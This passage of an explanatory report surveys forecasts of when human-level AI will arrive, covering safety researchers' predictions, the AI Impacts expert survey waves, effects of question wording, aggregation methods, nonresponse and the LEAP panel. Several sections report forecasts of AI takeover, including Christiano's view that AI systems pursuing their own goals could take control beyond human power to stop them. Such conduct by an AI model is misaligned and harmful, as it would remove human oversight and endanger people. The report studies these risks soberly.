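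One reader asked whether Greenblatt was giving too much weight to a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as impressive as possible, in which case it was weak evidence of what the company could do. Greenblatt's next forecast suggests the reader had a point, though Greenblatt had also considered the trend over the whole year.

By April 2026, Greenblatt had nearly doubled his probability for 2029, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when the results were easy to check. On such projects, AI can write its own tests and keep revising the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt had expected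 time horizons for these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but he now thought they were about twenty times as long.

Greenblatt tried using AI on two very large software projects. After an hour or two of guidance, it did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on them. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Much of AI research needs this kind of judgment, or experiments too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. He thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, which is a large part of why he still considered full automation by 2029 unlikely.

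His probability for the start of 2029 was back to roughly where it had been at the start of 2025, but with less than three years to go instead of four. He warns that his numbers shift when he thinks about them more. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation, then corrected himself, saying he had moved to slightly later dates on reflection. His April post also gives a median of early 2031, but for a weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Ajeya Cotra, another safety researcher, put a comparable milestone about a year earlier, in early 2030.

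### November 2026

In November 2026, many people in the community moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR reported on the pace of AI research inside Anthropic. One forecast came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

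In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. The takeover risk is lower than the chance of superintelligence partly because developers might slow down, and partly because superintelligence could arrive without taking over.

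His main reason is that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research. This gives them more and better research labor, which could produce better AI, which could in turn automate more research. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano described the risk as having moved from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to severe in the next six to twelve months.

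In April, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI would match the value of human AI researchers by the end of 2028. Christiano gives about the same chance of superintelligence, a much higher bar, more than a year earlier. The two forecasts were made seven months apart, and Greenblatt may have changed his mind again since. If AI still lacks judgment about which ideas to pursue, Christiano's scenario requires it to improve very quickly, or to make so many attempts that judgment matters less.

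Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of these changes but not all of the reasoning. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project considers it likely. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their progress, and that others were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

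### How far members of the community disagree

Some of the people most worried about AI are much less specific about dates. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's position that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

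The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also has a wide range. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His 25% date is three years earlier than the summit's median, and his 50% date is a year later, even though his definition leaves out physical work. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough, but is held back by confusion, invented facts and a poor ability to act on its own. He gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, mostly because he might be fundamentally wrong and because some smart people expect much slower progress.

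Others doubt that language models will lead to AGI at all. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), accepted that progress was rapid but was "more sure" than ever that such models would not scale to AGI. Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to some transformative or catastrophic technology. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between safety researchers, gives a fuller argument for doubt. The skeptic in the debate argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the idea, while language models don't form ideas in this way. The skeptic thinks people are really asking about this ability when they ask whether AGI is near.

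The other participant admitted to being heavily influenced by whichever colleague they had spoken to last. Their median for superintelligence was decades away after they talked to the skeptics, and much sooner after they talked to Daniel Kokotajlo. Olle Häggström's change of mind in November 2026 was also partly due to a colleague. He was already coming to think that enormous changes might be months rather than years away, and Häggström (2026) writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano's interview added to this. Safety researchers read one another's forecasts and go to the same meetings, so the close agreement among the 59 summit respondents is weaker evidence than if each had reached a date alone.

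## When do machine learning researchers at large expect it?

Most machine learning researchers have never published a date for human-level AI. Tens of thousands of people write papers for the main conferences each year, and many work on narrow technical problems where the question hardly comes up. To find out what they expect, AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published in certain leading venues to take its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods.

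The table shows the first three waves. The last column gives the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

| Wave | Invited | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 4,270 authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
| 2023 | About 18,500 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |

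AI Impacts invites anyone with a recent paper in the right venue, rather than choosing people for their outlook as the summit's organizers did. But at least 79% of those invited to each wave didn't reply. People who enjoy thinking about the future of AI are probably more likely to reply, and they may also expect HLMI sooner. Grace thinks people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

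The average curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI in 2025 for the 2016 wave and in 2027 for the 2023 wave. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, but this doesn't count against the 2016 respondents, who collectively gave that outcome a 90% chance. The 2023 wave's median date was 2047, but in October 2023 its respondents also collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about four years.

### From 2016 to 2022

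The first wave produced later dates than earlier surveys. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reported a simple median of 2057 for the most comparable question, whereas the earlier surveys Grace knew of had medians between 2035 and 2050. This surprised her because machine learning had advanced a good deal in the meantime, but it surprised her less given the new definition of HLMI. AI Impacts had changed the definition partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to describe a fairly low level of performance. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median was 2050, only had to imagine a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. So the later date in 2016 doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

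In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of machine learning researchers and recontacted some respondents from the 2016 survey, publishing the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The new sample gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every or almost every task that people can do now. This was close to the 2016 result, though "or almost every" makes the test slightly easier.

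The recontacted researchers' combined forecast, by contrast, moved later. In 2016 it gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, and three years later it gave the same chance by 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the group came to expect HLMI sooner, even though they and the new respondents expected several smaller milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had.

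Between 2016 and 2022, the date for the whole sample moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. During that time, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write passable prose on almost any subject. If a group's median date doesn't change, progress has on the whole been about as fast as the group expected. Many individuals may have found progress faster or slower than they expected, and newcomers to the field may have differed from the people who answered in 2016, but these changes roughly canceled out.

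### The thirteen-year jump

In the next wave, only fourteen months later in October 2023, the median date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier than in the previous wave. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24.

AI Impacts describes those fourteen months as "eventful". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic released rivals. An open letter that spring called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers therefore had new evidence of what AI could do, and it had also become more respectable to say that human-level AI might be near.

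AI Impacts also changed whom it surveyed. The sample grew about fourfold, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute to the move from two venues to six. The survey added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If researchers who published in the added venues expected HLMI earlier than those at the original two conferences did, the average could have moved even if the releases changed no one's mind.

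The questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so most of the jump must come from the respondents rather than the wording.

Suppose that nobody had changed their mind. Suppose also that half of the 2023 respondents were people whom AI Impacts would have invited under the old rules, and that they still had a median of 2060. To bring the overall date down to 2047, the other half would have needed a median of roughly 2034. That is about where the leaders of the AI safety community stood in February 2026, after more than two further years of progress. Authors at AAAI and ICLR in 2023 are very unlikely to have been so far ahead of their colleagues at NeurIPS, especially as many people publish at several of these conferences. (The arithmetic is crude, since averaging probability curves isn't the same as averaging dates,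 but a more careful version would have to be very different to rescue the idea.)

The argument is stronger if it is based on where respondents studied. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave dates 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. AAAI and IJCAI draw many of their authors from China, so adding them to the survey probably raised the share of Asian-educated respondents. If the gap was still 44 years in 2023, a shift of ten percentage points from the North American group to the Asian one would have brought the average forward by a little over four years. Explaining the whole thirteen-year jump would take a shift of about 30 percentage points. A smaller shift is easy to believe, and might explain a few of those years.

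Chance also plays a part in the shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because AI Impacts asked only some of the 738 respondents in 2022 about it. But the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which AI Impacts asked other respondents about, also moved earlier, by 48 years, though it remained after 2100. To explain both shifts, chance would have had to move the two dates in the same direction.

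Some well-known researchers said publicly that they had changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. One researcher can't represent thousands, but this change at least doesn't come from asking different people.

Most of the jump was therefore probably a real change of opinion, with some of it due to the new venues. Separating the two would have required surveying the same people in both years, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2016 and 2019. Comparing only their new 2019 sample with the 2016 sample would have shown no change, but the people who answered both surveys gave, if anything, dates fourteen years later the second time.

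It is unclear whether the change of opinion was fully justified. GPT-4 could pass professional exams that earlier models had failed, which is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than many people had thought. But most of the techniques behind ChatGPT were public before the 2022 wave, so respondents could already have taken them into account. Some may have changed their dates in 2023 because they had thought seriously about the question for the first time, or because their colleagues were talking about it.

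### Differences within the profession

The largest known difference between groups of machine learning researchers is regional. Grace reports that in the 2016 wave, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046), while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years (by 2090). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on that wave, also compares the two countries with the most respondents, reporting 28 years for people who had studied in China and 76 for people who had studied in the United States.

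These figures are the closest that the ESPAI comes to a forecast by Chinese researchers, but they don't show what people working in China thought. The paper sorted respondents by where they took their first degree, and many who had studied in Asia were by then working elsewhere. So differences in access to information between countries probably don't explain the gap, especially since respondents published at the same two conferences and read the same papers. People may have carried attitudes to technology from home, or those who moved abroad to work on AI may have been unusually hopeful about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Only 352 people replied in all, and the regional groups were even smaller.

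The 2018 paper found that neither seniority nor citations helped to predict when a researcher expected HLMI. Trusting the most eminent researchers over the rest would therefore lead to much the same forecast.

Individuals differ even more than the regions do. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers. It recommends that charts show the range covered by the middle half of respondents' curves, because earlier charts showed only a random selection of individual curves and so didn't measure how much experts disagree.

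Researchers seem not to know how widely their forecasts differ. In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half chose "not much", rather than a moderate amount or a lot. Many of them must have been wrong, because the forecasts varied so widely.

One likely reason is that people rarely discuss such dates with anyone outside their own group. A doctoral student in Toronto may know what the rest of the laboratory thinks and assume that everyone else agrees. Researchers who learned that equally qualified colleagues give dates forty years earlier would have reason to widen their own range.

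The profession's view is also hard to judge from what its members say in public. Grace points out that a listener can't tell whether the people who speak up are a loud minority or the visible part of a much larger group. She was referring to the dangers of AI, which worried respondents to the 2016 survey more than many people expected. Two-thirds of them thought that a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell was at least moderately important. Russell argues that a very capable system given slightly wrong goals will pursue them at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad. Nearly half wanted more research on safety, and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority.

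Machine learning researchers expect human-level AI later than safety researchers do, but many still think it could be catastrophic. In an earlier wave of the AI Impacts survey, respondents' combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away. In the 2023 wave, when the forecast date was closer, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

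### How old the answers are

Sarma and colleagues still quoted the 2047 date in their April 2026 review, when the survey answers behind it were two and a half years old. Their age is easy to miss because the 2023 wave appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in 2025, so the forecast may seem to date from 2025 when someone cites the journal version.

The delay was longer for the fourth wave. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts released the report in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month the report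 came out.

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the task they master last. How far the news from mathematics should move a researcher's forecast depends on which task the researcher expected that to be. Someone who expected it to be original mathematics has to revise their forecast a great deal, while the news matters much less to someone who was waiting for a robot that can rewire an old house.

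An even larger survey also relies on old answers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe to be the largest such sample. They wanted to know whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, match what researchers in general think. The paper is dated March 2026, but the team collected the answers in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025), before the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they produced much of the progress since. Of those who answered, 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks, but these views may have changed since.

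Every large published wave of the ESPAI therefore predates the advances of 2026. A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, also predates them. About three-quarters of its respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

A new survey wave would probably give an earlier date than 2047, but past waves are a poor guide to how much earlier. The date moved by one year over the six years that included the transformer and GPT-3, then by thirteen years over the fourteen months that included ChatGPT. Researchers seem to revise their forecasts in jumps, perhaps when a system appears that they can all try themselves.

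The gap between machine learning researchers and the AI safety community may also partly reflect when each group was surveyed. The summit attendees' median of 2033 for AGI is fourteen years earlier than the machine learning researchers' 2047 for HLMI. But the attendees answered 28 months later, and machine learning researchers' forecasts had already moved by almost fourteen years in half that time. Some of the difference is surely real, given how differently people come to join the two groups, and some comes from the stricter definition of HLMI, but the rest may be due only to the survey dates.

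In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Some of them presumably now expect human-level AI soon, but people can want to slow AI down without expecting that. They may be worried about something unrelated to HLMI, such as cyberattacks or the loss of jobs, or they might give HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and still think that chance too high to accept.

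## How much do wording and arithmetic move the date?

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and the group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group the same question about every occupation (FAOL), and that group's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions about AI, yet their dates were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues report a gap of this kind in all of the first three waves of the survey.

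| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap | 10% chance of HLMI by | 10% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

The gap is much smaller for the 10% dates. Researchers who were asked about jobs were almost as willing as the others to say that full automation might come soon, but far less willing to say that it probably would by mid-century.

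### Tasks and jobs

A world with HLMI should already have FAOL, or nearly, so greater difficulty shouldn't explain FAOL's later date. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it.

The instructions did differ in that only the HLMI group had to rule out major disruptions to science, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters. That can't explain much of the gap. According to a reanalysis for AI Impacts, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast has passed 50%. For disasters to account for the whole difference, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely that one will have held back automation by 2051, and few people who publish at AI conferences can be that pessimistic.

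The questions about particular occupations that came just before FAOL probably matter more. Respondents had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen. They most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones, so many of them had just been thinking about work like their own, while the HLMI group had no such reminder. Someone who has just decided that mathematicians won't be automated until 2100 can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs.

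Even single occupations get late dates, though. In the 2023 forecasts, surgeons and AI researchers both become replaceable after HLMI arrives, which makes no sense if HLMI includes everything they do. Perhaps "task" suggests something small to people in this field, who test their systems on short, well-defined problems. When AI Impacts asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments, respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. "Surgeon" may bring to mind years of training, emergencies and responsibility for a patient's life.

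Careless answers could also explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 wave "full of contradictions". About 7% of respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is like saying HLMI is 50% likely within ten years but only 30% likely within twenty. AI Impacts deleted those answers. But carelessness alone should scatter answers in both directions, and FAOL has come out later than HLMI in all three waves. Hurried respondents may well be more easily swayed by the wording, but the wording would still be needed to explain why their answers shift in one direction.

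So most of the gap probably comes from how AI Impacts asked the question. A future wave could test this by asking half of the FAOL group the same question without first asking about particular jobs.

AI Impacts also estimated the date without asking about all tasks or all jobs. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. It supports the HLMI date only weakly, because neither milestone can be reached until the slowest area, not just the median one, reaches human level.

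People mostly quote the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Tom Adamczewski, who did the reanalysis for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts has done this too. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) led with the HLMI date and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

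### Naming a year or naming a probability

Within each group, AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half received three dates and supplied the probabilities, which is the fixed-years framing. The dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for FAOL. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency.

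In 2023, the respondents who supplied years collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition at ten to fifteen years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

The effect is just as visible in the raw answers. The table gives the median response to each question.

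| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% | 10% |

Survey respondents gave earlier forecasts when asked to name a year than when asked for the probability by a given year. When asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median respondent named one within 20 years. When asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%. The same pattern appears for more familiar work. For retail salespeople, only about 15% of those who named a year put the 50% point in 2043 or later, but when AI Impacts supplied the year 2043, the median probability was 50%.

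Grace and colleagues don't explain this. One likely reason is that asking people for the year when the chance reaches 90% leads them to assume there is such a year. They can write "never", but hardly anyone does. People asked for the probability ten years from now can write zero, and the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%. It isn't obvious which form better reflects what respondents believe.

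The move to earlier dates after 2022 holds even after allowing for wording and arithmetic. The half of respondents whose question drew later dates still gave a 34-year wait, shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues report for both halves together in 2022. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions each time, so a change between waves is easier to trust than a gap between two questions in the same wave.

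### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers rather than drawing a curve, and AI Impacts turned those numbers into a single date in four steps.

AI Impacts first cleaned the answers. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, it changed the answer to 10. It changed "never" to 100 million years.

It then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at zero today and can have a long tail into the future. The chance that the wait is about t years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the person's answers. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through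 all three points.

Next, AI Impacts averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. It then found the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Suppose Farah, Gil and Hana answer in 2023. The last two columns show the approximate height of their fitted curves 30 and 49 years later.

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Curve at 30 years | Curve at 49 years |
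|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years | 65% | 82% |
| Gil | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years | 50% | 68% |
| Hana | 100 years | 200 years | 350 years | 0% | 1% |
| Average | | | | 38% | 50% |

The median of their three medians is Gil's 30 years, which gives 2053. The averaged curve is only at 38% by then and reaches 50% in 2072, so the same three forecasts give dates 19 years apart. Hana's curve adds almost nothing to the average for the first half-century, so Farah's and Gil's have to average about 75% before the three together reach 50%.

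The person in the middle estimates 2053, while someone who trusted all three equally should think the event has a 50% chance of happening by 2072.

Averaging probabilities at least limits the effect of one extreme answer. If Hana had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the date when the averaged curve crosses 50% would be less than a year later. Averaging the years themselves would raise the mean wait from 83 years to 683. In the real data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. A mean that large can result even if fewer than one answer in a hundred is "never".

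In the 2023 HLMI data, averaging made the date slightly earlier. Among people who supplied years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the averaged curve crossed 50% after 17. The 2033 date from the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit was also the median of the years people named for a 50% chance, in their case of AGI. The matching figure for the machine learning researchers is 2043, so the gap between the groups is ten years instead of fourteen, before allowing for the different definitions and survey dates.

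### Which choices matter most

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. The combined forecast barely moved when he replaced the standard gamma curves with curves that pass through all three of each person's points, even though he found that the gamma curves fit more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve turned this into 99.98%.

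How he combined people's forecasts did matter. He took the median probability for each year instead of the average, which in the example above would return Gil's curve. This makes the combined forecast look more confident, because it starts rising later and then climbs faster. He rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low". He also pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of one question.

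| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL date of 2110 is six years earlier than the published 2116, although he was trying to reproduce the same method. The gap isn't very worrying, because the FAOL curve is so flat. It takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, and then more than seven centuries to reach 80%. A change of wording that lowered everyone's probability by five points would therefore delay the 50% date by a decade or more. The HLMI curve is much steeper up to 2047, so the same change would move its date by less.

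The FAOL average also obscures a split among respondents. When they were in effect asked about 2100, they gave full automation an average probability of about 50%, but one large cluster was nearly certain that it would have happened by then and another was nearly certain that it wouldn't have.

Adamczewski pooled the two questions partly because he expects readers to remember only one number and, if given two, to pick whichever suits them. He has a point, given what people cite. But 2073 is not the answer to any question respondents were asked, and pooling hides the most interesting result in the data, that the answer depends heavily on whether the question uses the word "task" or "occupation". Quoting both dates takes only a few more words. It is easier to accept his other recommendation, which is to give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of the 50% date alone.

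### Who didn't answer

This arithmetic uses only the answers of the 15% of researchers who took part. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. If those researchers also expect HLMI later, the published dates are too early.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It gave respondents $50 or an equivalent reward, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who began it reached the end. Even the question people skipped most often, about when AI researchers would be replaceable, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it.

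The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as researchers overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Of these groups, the one in Asia affects the dates most. In the 2023 wave, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported where they had studied. If they replied at 84% of the overall rate, their true share of the profession is about 46%, and correcting for this would make the HLMI date a little under a year earlier. AI Impacts also concludes that this bias makes the published dates too late, not too early as critics fear.

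Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the survey either. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the survey's estimated chance of HLMI by that year from 50% to about 46%.

In the 2023 data, researchers from the added venues and those from the original two conferences gave HLMI dates about three months apart, so the added venues explain almost none of the thirteen-year jump.

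These checks cover only what AI Impacts could look up or ask. They can't show what the other 85% think, since two researchers of the same age, country and citation count may disagree completely about AI. Katja Grace accepts that some bias probably remains, and suggests offering a few people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently. That would be a good and fairly cheap test. For comparison, the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

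### Comparing two published dates

Before treating a difference between two dates as a disagreement about AI, it helps to check the following:

- Do both dates refer to the same event, in the same words? Baobao Zhang and colleagues reworded HLMI for their 2019 survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of their data is not directly comparable with its own.
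- Did respondents forecast the event itself? Some LEAP questions ask what share of the panel will later agree that something has happened, and the report described in *Introducing LEAP* at first presented one set of answers as plain probabilities.
- Did respondents name a year or a probability?
- Is the date the median person's answer, or the point where an averaged curve reaches 50%?
- What happened to people who said "never"? AI Impacts counted them, while Müller and Bostrom left them out of their medians.
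- Whom did the organizers invite, how many replied, and in what month?
- How far apart are the 10% or 20% dates? Two forecasts whose 50% dates are 69 years apart may differ by only ten years on when to start preparing.

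## What do forecasters, economists and policy experts expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid some of these problems. The institute has gone back to the same panel about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. It tells panelists in advance how it will decide whether a forecast has come true, so it can later check who was right. (AI soon beat the experts' 2026 forecast on one hard programming test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.)

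By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute wanted the kind of expert a policymaker would consult, so it looked for highly cited authors, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at well-known think tanks. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

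The institute drew up lists of about 4,000 people in the four fields, but only 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those it first invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those first invited and 28% of respondents. The institute gave underrepresented groups more weight, which hardly changed the results. But like AI Impacts' checks on its own respondents, this weighting can't account for the opinions of people who didn't respond.

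### A date with a condition attached

The institute first published the panel's forecasts of when AGI would arrive after the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

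The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it [AGI] will occur by 2050". That date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it doesn't mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, as most readers would assume. The table accounts for this by multiplying each figure by 80%.

| | Chance of AGI, supposing it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI |
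|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That figure is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The experts' curve is flattening by then, so a smooth line would reach it a little earlier. If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their 50% date is in the mid-2050s.

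This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The person with the median answer to one may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, supposing it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Jia | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Kofi | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 48% |

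Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, as in the real data, but the median of the three overall chances is 48%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each panelist's estimates before taking the median. Until it does, 2057 is a better estimate of the experts' 50% date than 2050, but it could easily be off by several years.

A footnote to the institute's summary defines AGI as a system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

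### Forecasting a vote

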